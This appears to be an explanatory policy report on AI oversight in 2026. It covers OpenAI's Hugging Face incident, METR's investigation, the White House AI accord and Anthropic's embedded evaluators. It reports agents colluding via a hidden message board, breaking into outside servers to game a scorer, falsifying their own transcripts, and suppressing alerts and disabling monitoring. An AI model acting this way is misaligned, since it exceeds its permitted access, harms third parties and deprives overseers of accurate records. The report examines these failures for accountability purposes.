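The third change is disputed. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models could contribute to catastrophes and designed ways to prevent that. Senior staff in existing teams reportedly took over its work on subjects such as biological risk and cyberattacks. OpenAI described the change as part of a "streamlining process" before its stock market listing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*.

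OpenAI rejected the Financial Times report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told TNW (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026), adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The newspaper had not withdrawn its report when TNW added the denial to its article on 18 August.

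In both accounts, different senior people handle different risks. The accounts differ on whether those people still form a team, which depends partly on what OpenAI means by "team". In April 2025 a spokesperson had already said that preparedness work was spread across multiple teams, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. By then the preparedness team had lost two leaders in under a year.

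OpenAI later seemed to want a single leader for this work again. In December 2025 it advertised for a head of preparedness to develop threat models, run tests and set risk thresholds (SiliconANGLE, 2025). It hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026, but after about five months he moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI. OpenAI's denial did not name a successor, so there is stronger evidence that it lost a dedicated head than that it lost the team.

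### Was it a loss?

TNW's main concern was that no single team now has a full view of safety. Critics of the July merger made the related argument that safety staff who report to a research leader have less independence and less power to delay a product.

There is also a reasonable case for the new arrangement. A central risk team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them. Specialists who work beside the engineers may notice problems earlier and get them fixed more easily. TNW noted that many security organisations had reorganised this way and considered it an improvement.

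The run-up to the Hugging Face attack gives each side some support. In late May, one of OpenAI's internal teams saw agents communicating without permission and using the internet. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Someone with a view across training, testing and security might have connected the two. But even by the Financial Times' account, the Preparedness team still existed then, and it did not prevent the failure.

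OpenAI made its first major risk decision within about a week of the reported break-up. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its unreleased model Astra (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026)). It confirmed the "critical" rating on 1 September. No OpenAI model had reached that level before, and the rating required safeguards even during development. So OpenAI could still reach a conclusion about risk that restricted its own work. However, the rating concerned only cybersecurity, which a cyber specialist is well placed to judge. A danger that involved several subjects, such as a model that could both automate research and hack the systems monitoring it, would be a harder test.

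Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group advises on safeguards and OpenAI's leadership decides. TNW's statement that a named team owned such decisions under the old structure therefore overstates that team's formal power. The advisory group can still consider all the risks together, but it depends on other people's tests, and the changes at the end of July affected who runs them.

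### The Hugging Face incident

In July OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. Many of them had tasks they could not complete in the required way, and they looked for ways to cheat. They began communicating through an improvised message board, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's servers between 10 and 13 July. Agents running an internal research model did most of this, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, also took part. OpenAI says that the agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and that the incident did not affect OpenAI customers' data.

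The public learned about it in stages:

| Date in 2026 | What became public |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible |
| 28 July | OpenAI disclosed that the models had also got into four accounts on other services |
| 29 July | OpenAI announced that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, were investigating |
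| 5 August | OpenAI staff told the Black Hat security conference that agents had been communicating for months |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its technical report, and METR published its own findings |

OpenAI's security staff noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. The company then promptly disclosed its role, but Hugging Face had already detected the attack, stopped it and told the public.

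The first disclosure was also incomplete. OpenAI (2026) called its findings preliminary and described the main model as "pre-release", which suggested that customers might soon get it. A week later the company said it had never intended to release the model. The original post did not mention the message board or the signs in May. Staff preparing the post may not have known about them, which would be further evidence that information was not reaching the right people.

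On 18 August, Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that even after the Black Hat talk, the public did not know exactly what OpenAI had asked the agents to do. Without a full account, she wrote, it was hard to say whether the company's new security measures were adequate.

### METR's investigation

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR had publicly urged AI companies to log cases of agents misbehaving and to investigate the most serious ones in depth. On 29 July, METR agreed with OpenAI to join an investigation that was already under way. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their METR report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes the terms of the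 work and the findings.

OpenAI chose the period METR could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and the two agreed on seven questions. The first six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they worked together, and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the bad behaviour. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes. It also excluded the warning signs in May and the agents' later breach of OpenAI's own systems. California's lawsuit against OpenAI is largely about such matters, so METR's report can't settle whether the company ignored warnings.

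METR took no payment, but it used free access to OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

#### How the access grew

The investigators had planned to spend two days on site. OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts (records of an agent's actions and written reasoning), then about 200 more. On a second visit, they found that the transcripts covered only a minority of the activity in the attack. OpenAI repeated the investigators' analysis with a larger sample and put the share covered at roughly 30%. It then invited them back for a third visit and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had.

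METR believes the final collection captured a bit over 90% of the activity on the main message board. The repeat visits changed the findings, because the investigators learned only on the third that some agents had falsified parts of their own records. OpenAI deserves credit for twice extending the work, since it could have held METR to the original two days. But an investigator with direct access to the company's data would not have needed three visits to find out how much was missing.

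METR's investigators could request data from OpenAI but could not retrieve it from the company's systems themselves. They also could not run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. They did speak in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

#### What METR found

About 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. Some coordinated by assigning work to others. Agents sometimes risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Those that joined the attack recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical, but did so because they expected it to help the group cheat.

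METR searched the transcripts for agents that tried to warn a human. It found none, though between three and six briefly considered it. OpenAI's report does describe some agents that refused to take part.

At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified entries. All the falsification METR found was small in scale and aimed at fooling the automated scorer, not people.

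OpenAI had said in July that the models broke into Hugging Face to get test solutions, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. The models thought the scorer would check whether they had solved their tasks in the permitted way, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. This matters for preventing a repeat, because hiding the answers better would not have removed the models' main reason for attacking.

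#### The limits of the investigation

The material was far too large for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR did not catch its AI agents lying, but was not confident it would have noticed if they had.

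OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except for the general scope and terms of the work. It let METR quote only thirty extracts from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. METR said that, apart from the cuts it noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

METR disclosed that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions and calls the exercise an excellent precedent. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, the version posted to the forum LessWrong, accused OpenAI of demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the US agency that investigates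 transport accidents, required by law if companies don't agree to it.

The comparison with accident investigation is useful because accident investigators also examine the operator's mistakes. Under its terms, METR learned a great deal about the agents but much less about OpenAI. In late September, OpenAI included investigations of critical incidents in its broader plans for outside assessment, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti*. The value of these investigations depends on whether investigators may also examine the company's decisions.

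### What OpenAI promised in August

On 18 August OpenAI set out its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. Forlini reported that OpenAI had never paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns before. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, but that it had made them more urgent.

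The post also contained several promises about what would come next:

| Promise | What OpenAI had done by 6 December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a technical report "in the coming weeks" | Published on 26 August | Kept |
| "Evolve" the Preparedness Framework | No revised version had appeared | No verdict: no deadline |
| "Share more of what we learn" | Disclosed six further incidents and a reporting framework on 16 September; published more on monitoring in the autumn | Too vague to judge |
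| "Involve external organizations" | METR and Redwood reported on 26 August; OpenAI announced four outside assessors on 16 November | Too vague to judge |

#### The technical report

OpenAI published the report eight days after promising it. In its summary, the company admits that staff had seen early signs in May, and that it had systems for monitoring agents' written reasoning but had not used them on the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

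Outsiders can't confirm that estimate from METR's work. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and its agreement did not cover checking the company's claims. The two reports came out on the same day, so readers could still compare their accounts of the agents' behaviour.

#### The safety framework

OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company's own post used the weaker word "evolve" and gave no date. The post added little to OpenAI's 2025 *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which called the framework a "living document" that the company expected to keep updating.

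OpenAI was still using the old version when it rated Astra on 1 September. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which explains how the company manages risk from training through deployment, including by isolating and monitoring models. The document includes some of what a revised framework would need, but it describes current practice and doesn't set new rules. In May, OpenAI had also published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices match legal requirements in California and Europe, but that framework predates the August promise and so can't fulfil it.

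The delay matters because the incident exposed a gap in the existing rules. The 2025 framework focuses on whether a model is safe to release, and requires safeguards during development only at the highest level of danger. The model behind most of the attack was never going to be released. OpenAI has since tightened its practice, for example by requiring monitoring whenever its more capable models use software tools in training or tests. These measures are not yet in the framework, so OpenAI can relax them without amending it.

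#### Sharing more and involving outsiders

On 16 September OpenAI published a procedure for disclosing misalignment incidents, which aims to tell the public even before an investigation is complete. OpenAI also described six incidents that it had not previously reported, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. One occurred in October 2025, eleven months before the public learned of it, when a model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source.

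Under the new procedure, staff report incidents to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further. OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other companies, researchers and regulators. Such criteria would be a considerable improvement, because OpenAI currently judges which of its own failures are worth investigating.

OpenAI's August plans relied heavily on monitoring, and some later disclosures were about weaknesses in it. According to the Associated Press's summary of California's complaint, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, but the finding makes the company's estimate of how early it would have caught the Hugging Face attack less reassuring.

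When OpenAI promised to involve outside organisations, it was already partly doing so through its work with METR. On 16 November it went further, announcing assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

### Three dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on model safety. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that only two of them investigated the Hugging Face attack, although some coverage said all three did. Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood, and Balesni said he had also worked on the investigation. Wang had helped popularise "pacing", the idea of slowing the development of advanced AI so that safety work can catch up.

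OpenAI said the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that each had done so more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also cited a "significant breach of trust", according to *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026). The company denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns, but did not publish details of the violations.

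The researchers gave separate accounts of what OpenAI had told them:

- Korbak said the only reason he heard was the way he had communicated with METR. Nobody told him what he had said wrong or put the reason in writing, and talking to METR was his job. He believed OpenAI had really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.
- Balesni said OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. The researchers' joint letter says he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).
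- Wang said OpenAI had accused her of opening an executive's email. She replied that she had once needed access to the inbox for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it.

These accounts are closer to OpenAI's than the argument around them suggests, since both sides describe a dispute over information. Wang's case does not appear to involve METR. The two sides disagree about whether the three broke any rules and whether that was the true reason for firing them. Only internal records, such as the messages to METR and the email logs, could settle this. METR received at least some of Korbak's messages but declined to comment.

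Outside opinion mostly favoured the researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz, who sympathised with them, wrote in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI's record made scepticism reasonable, but accepted that the company might have good reasons it could not easily disclose. Its silence is therefore weak evidence either way. If Korbak's account is right, OpenAI also gave no written explanation, which is harder to defend because an employee can't answer an accusation without knowing what it is.

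California's whistleblower law may not help Korbak much, because it covers reports to officials and responsible managers, not to METR. His internal warnings about monitoring might qualify if he raised them with a responsible manager, but he would still need to show that they contributed to his dismissal.

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. They asked the company to bring in outside evaluators, as it had promised, to ensure its models' reasoning can still be monitored, and to support open discussion between its researchers and outsiders. They also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI replied that it strongly agreed with their recommendations.

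Rules on what employees may tell outside evaluators would be especially useful, because evaluators learn a lot from informal conversations with staff. METR's August investigation depended on researchers who were willing to answer questions. Employees who don't know what they may say are safest saying very little, even when the company has formally agreed to cooperate.

Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. It did not, and in November it announced METR as one of four assessors. It is harder to tell whether the remaining staff have become more guarded with outsiders, because employees who are afraid to speak are unlikely to say so in public.

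## Government testing agreements and the White House accord of September 2026

METR could investigate the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI agreed to it, and only to the extent OpenAI allowed. Government testers in the United States and Britain also mostly depend on companies' consent. They have had good access to some models since 2024, but the public often learns what they found only from the model's developer. In September 2026, six companies signed an accord at the White House that included a promise to work with outside auditors. The accord had no deadlines, but in December the companies agreed to some, the earliest of which is 31 December 2026.

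### The testing agreements

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute would work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. The institute did not publish the text of the agreements.

The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and focused it more on national security, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and foreign AI models. CAISI continued the testing and reached further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

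Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute has no power to demand access to a model or to stop a release.

### What testers receive and what they publish

In late 2024 the two institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published joint reports on both. According to the Claude report, publicly available jailbreaks in most cases got past the safeguards that the American testers tried. The report came out four weeks after the model, too late to inform the first customers, but it showed that a government tester could publish unfavorable results about a company that had given it access.

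Testers have since had deeper access. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had given the British institute prototypes of unreleased safeguards, versions of its models that don't refuse harmful requests, and the written reasoning of the system that monitors for misuse. The institute sent back more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI also said it fixed the flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day. This kind of outside testing probably does the most to make a product safer, because testers can see how the defences work and the company can fix flaws before attackers find them. But the public knows about it mainly through OpenAI's own summary.

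CAISI has been more willing to publish findings about companies that have no agreement with it. In September 2025 it published a long evaluation that found models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek much easier to hijack than American ones. CAISI needed no permission because anyone can download DeepSeek's models, and it had no working relationship with the company to protect.

### Access before release

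President Trump's Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, made testing before release more regular. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), describes a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before public release, apparently prompted by the models' hacking abilities. The government can have access for up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The order also provides for classified benchmarking, according to a summary in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*. Secrecy makes sense for some tests, such as how well a model can attack a power grid, but it also means that outsiders won't know which tests a model failed.

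The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the government has other ways to restrict models. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the public can't read any rules for it.

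In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), campaigners asked the administration in September to publish its framework for reviewing AI models. They argued that Congress needed the framework to write its own rules, and that the public should be able to oversee the government's reviews. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) reported that the administration was still withholding information about the framework in early November. So when Google said Gemini 4 Argon was going through the voluntary process, outsiders had little idea what the process involved or what would count as passing.

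### The accord of 29 September

Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence at a lunch on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. Five of the executives were chief executives: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Elon Musk (xAI), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta). The sixth was OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

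Several others attended without signing. Hindustan Times lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir. The missing signatures of Microsoft and Amazon are notable because both companies build their own models and signed the 2023 White House commitments.

The accord's text came largely from one of the companies it covers. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported that the idea grew out of a conversation Zuckerberg had at a state dinner the week before. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that he then circulated a draft and Huang helped gather support. Two people told Politico that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the wording.

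The signatories promised four "layers of controls and audits", which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

1. Internal controls. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release. It pays particular attention to cybersecurity and to biological and chemical threats, and ensures that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways."
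2. An internal checking team. These staff make sure that the controls are working and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator, who independently assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended."
4. An independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the internal teams and the outsiders and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The first layer's one real strength is that it applies before release, which is when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The clause about hacking was plainly a response to such incidents. Three of the six signatories had recently disclosed that their models had reached systems outside their tests (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

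In the third layer, an auditor checks only whether controls operate as the company intended. A company that intends to monitor only a tenth of its agents' activity would pass if it did so, even though a disaster could occur in the other nine tenths. Nobody in the four layers is responsible for telling the public whether the controls are good enough.

The fourth layer requires less than OpenAI has already promised two attorneys general. A committee under the accord only has to oversee and receive reports, while OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release.

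### Could anyone catch a breach?

In the accord, companies "implement", "empower" and "designate", and they say they are committed to doing so whether or not a law requires it. This firm language is a clear improvement on promises to "explore" outside testing, but most of the other features that make a promise checkable were missing on the day of signing.

The companies set no deadline, so one that had done nothing months later could still say it was working on it. They chose no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard noted, and promised only to meet regularly to develop standards. They didn't say what an auditor would be allowed to see. Each company can pick its own evaluator and decide whether to publish the findings, according to Business Today's *Trump’s AI push*, and the accord has no penalty for breaking it.

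The lack of any provision on publication seems the most damaging of these omissions. An auditor could report serious failures to the board committee, and the company could ignore them without the public ever knowing. Every promise in the accord concerns either the company's internal arrangements or outside review, and none is a transparency commitment.

The clause on hacking is a partial exception because signatories promise a result. If a signatory's agent breaks into another organisation's systems, the company has presumably failed to "ensure" that this doesn't happen. The victim might well notice and say so, as Hugging Face did.

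The accord's scope is also unclear. The signatories wrote that "every company" training and deploying frontier models should have the four layers, but six executives can't bind companies that didn't sign. Crowell & Moring observes that few companies train such models, while a great many deploy them.

### "Morally binding"

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution, and praised the companies' "self-policing". Courts usually enforce a constitution, but a company that breaks this accord faces embarrassment and perhaps an angry president. That threat carries some weight because his administration recently forced a company to withdraw its best models, but it depends on whether the president cares about the breach.

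Zuckerberg defended the accord more modestly, telling reporters that it was "a start" that the whole industry could agree on and that nobody meant it to be the last word. Amodei, who has argued for slowing frontier development, also called it a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, sounded more satisfied and said that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The text is compatible with either view, since it allows that turning the steps into law "may make sense" over time.

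The argument that the accord is a first step has some merit. Six rivals have now agreed in writing that outsiders should examine their controls, which will make it awkward for any of them to tell legislators that audits are unworkable. Lawmakers are also moving toward outside review. According to Crowell & Moring, Illinois requires safety audits, California has created a process for validating AI auditors, and the FRONTIER Act before Congress includes independent evaluation. The firm sees a risk in the companies' promise to meet regularly on standards, because plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits alleging that AI companies coordinated to slow development.

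Breaching the accord carries legal risk even though the text sets no penalty. In *What’s In A Name?* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter explains that regulators or private parties could sue a signatory for unfair or deceptive practices if it failed to do what it had announced. A publicly traded company, such as Meta or Nvidia, could also face action by the Securities and Exchange Commission if the gap between its promise and its conduct materially misled investors. The four layers might also come to define reasonable care for companies that never signed, through contracts, insurance or court cases. These outcomes are possible but not likely in the near term. A plaintiff would first need to discover the breach, and the accord gives outsiders little help with that.

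### Dates at last

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who were to report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities. It met the six companies on 3 December. Afterwards the White House published a set of dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| What each company agreed to do | Deadline |
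|---|---|
| Hire an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Set up an in-house team to keep watch on model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a dated roadmap for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| "Aim" to have an independent board committee meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

This is the best evidence for the first-step defence, because the companies fixed the accord's most obvious defect within ten weeks. But the pledges are still voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. The pledge on the committee meeting has the weakest wording, because a company that doesn't hold one can say that it aimed to.

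The word "hire" may also be a problem, because companies could think they have to pay a reviewer to comply. The accord itself allows an "auditor or evaluator" and does not mention payment, and METR takes no payment for its reviews.

The White House statement, as reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), doesn't name an auditor or committee at any company. The next table therefore uses the companies' other announcements up to 6 December. "Not found" means that no public announcement was found, though the company may still have such an arrangement.

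| Signatory | Outside evaluator named | Independent board committee named |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Accenture and METR | Not found; the Long-Term Benefit Trust is not a board committee |
| OpenAI | METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce | Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board |
| Google | Not found for its controls, though outsiders tested Gemini 4 Argon | Not found |
| Meta | Not found | Not found |
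| xAI (owned by SpaceX) | Not found | Not found |
| Nvidia | Not found | Not found |

Anthropic's embedded evaluators and OpenAI's embedded assessors come from separate promises the companies made in September. They satisfy the accord only if they examine each company's controls as well as its models. OpenAI's committee is a good candidate for the fourth layer, although most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board and the accord doesn't define "independent".

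None of the six had missed a deadline by 6 December, so it is too early to judge any of them. Even on 1 January, outsiders will be limited in what they can check, because the roadmap is the only item due in December that the companies agreed to announce. A company could form its team and sign a contract with an auditor without telling anyone.

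## Anthropic's embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, before Anthropic signed the White House accord, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it with employee-like access, a more demanding arrangement than an outside auditor. Anthropic announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. METR can publish its findings without the company's approval, but no report is known to have appeared by early December. Outsiders therefore don't yet know how the arrangement works when a finding is damaging.

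### The pledge

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack. He worried that within six to twelve months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had.

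Embedded evaluators were the first of Amodei's three steps. The second and third, coordination among companies in democratic countries and then among governments worldwide, need agreement from others. Anthropic could take the first step alone, and Amodei wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing to this step now." He also called on governments to require it of other frontier developers.

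Under the pledge, a team of outside evaluators gets "ongoing, employee-like access", and Amodei named METR as an example of a suitable organisation. The team verifies that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, reports incidents, and helps assess both the training process and the finished model to see whether the AI behaves as intended. Its duties don't include stopping a training run or a release, so the same people still decide on safety at Anthropic. Cotra noted that by late September the company had also reported slowing some of its training to improve safety.

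### What an insider can check

A tester who receives a finished model can see how it behaves during testing. As Anthropic explained in September, an embedded evaluator can also watch the model develop during training, follow the decisions about how to build and deploy it, and talk to the employees involved.

Anthropic's filters were off for eleven months, but only for contractors, so testing the public version of Claude could not have revealed the problem. Someone with access to internal records might have found it. But Anthropic's own staff had that access and missed the gap for months, so an embedded evaluator would also have needed to look in the right place.

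Outsiders also can't normally test the systems a company uses to monitor its own AI agents. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's list of updates.

Inside access can also change a published figure. In the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model, Anthropic reported that its AI progress had sped up by a factor of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR later put the figure at 1.9, explaining that it had included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The correction is small, but METR could not have made it using only public models.

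### The terms of 15 October

Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems similar to an employee's. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, Infobae reported.

The evaluators do not get access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models (how they are built). The first two exceptions are easy to defend, but the third is more awkward because a model's architecture can affect how easily people can monitor its reasoning. Anthropic worries about leaks, since evaluators may also work with its competitors. Evaluators would have to ask Anthropic, the company they are evaluating, for permission to see architectural details. Anthropic says it will generally try to share them after an internal approval when there is a strong enough reason, according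 to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

METR's six-person team has signed binding agreements and works apart from the rest of the organisation. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the team is doing. This separation protects Anthropic's secrets but makes it harder for the team to ask colleagues for a second opinion.

METR may publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require only narrow cuts in categories fixed in advance. METR may publicly dispute a cut as long as it doesn't reveal the removed material, so readers can learn that something important is missing but can't judge whether the cut was justified.

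These terms are much better than those for METR's October review of the misalignment section, which Anthropic could have vetoed. An evaluator who knows a company could block a report may write more cautiously, even if the company never blocks one.

### Three tiers of access

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among the things an evaluator needs, and aims to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. However, only METR has the full arrangement. Reuters describes three tiers:

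| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator placed there in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Information for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; the evaluator can publicly challenge Anthropic's cuts | Not reported |
| Third | Employee-like | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report. The gap in the filters affects this chapter, so one of Anthropic's most embarrassing disclosures is getting outside review on the weakest terms. But SecureBio published a pilot review of the previous report, which suggests that Anthropic doesn't routinely withhold approval. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the current review.

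### The dispute over publication

METR's right to publish had been uncertain. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

Another person told Reuters that the companies and evaluators often disagreed because the same information can be both valuable intellectual property and important evidence about risk. For example, a new method that lets AI do more of a company's research would help evaluators judge how quickly the danger is growing, but it would also be what a competitor most wanted to copy.

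On 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed its own terms for such work. It asked companies to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to disclose redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's terms meet the request on redactions. As reported, they do less to guarantee timely publication, because neither Reuters nor Infobae mentions a deadline. Even without a veto, a company could delay a report by taking a long time to decide what to redact. Under GovAI's proposal for public reports at least every quarter, the first would be due by mid-January 2027.

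The right to publish a conclusion is also much less useful if evaluators can't publish the evidence behind it. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argued that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. This would let competitors learn from each other's safety practices, scientists outside the industry help set standards, and outsiders judge the evaluators. If evaluators publish only a verdict, it is hard to tell a careful evaluator from one that is too friendly to the company.

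### Who chooses and who pays

Anthropic chooses its evaluators. Because the arrangement is voluntary, the company can presumably also end it, although dismissing METR after a critical report would be very embarrassing.

METR says in its account of its finances that it takes nothing from Anthropic or other AI companies except free use of their models, and that it refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Its supporters include foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

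The access itself creates a subtler dependence. METR exists to study the most advanced AI, and it can't do much of that work if companies stop giving it access. A similar concern had already affected how it drafted some of its Hugging Face report. Six people who share an office with the staff they assess may feel similar pressure.

### The Accenture partnership

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would also provide embedded evaluators. Faculty, an AI company that Accenture had acquired, would lead the work, which includes attacking models to find flaws, assessing their alignment and testing safeguards.

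Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this. Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). The two companies had earlier formed a joint business group to help other businesses adopt Claude, and Anthropic said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on it. Accenture therefore has a commercial reason to want Claude to look safe, even if its fee doesn't depend on its findings. It fails the test researchers proposed in September, that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies.

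Anthropic says there is no settled way to fund embedded evaluation. It would prefer money from governments or a pooled fund in the long term, but is paying Accenture for now, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. It was also talking to nonprofits, including METR, about embedded evaluations that the nonprofits would fund themselves. The Accenture deal isn't exclusive, so Anthropic can add evaluators and Accenture can work for other developers. Anthropic also stressed that it remains responsible for the safety of its models.

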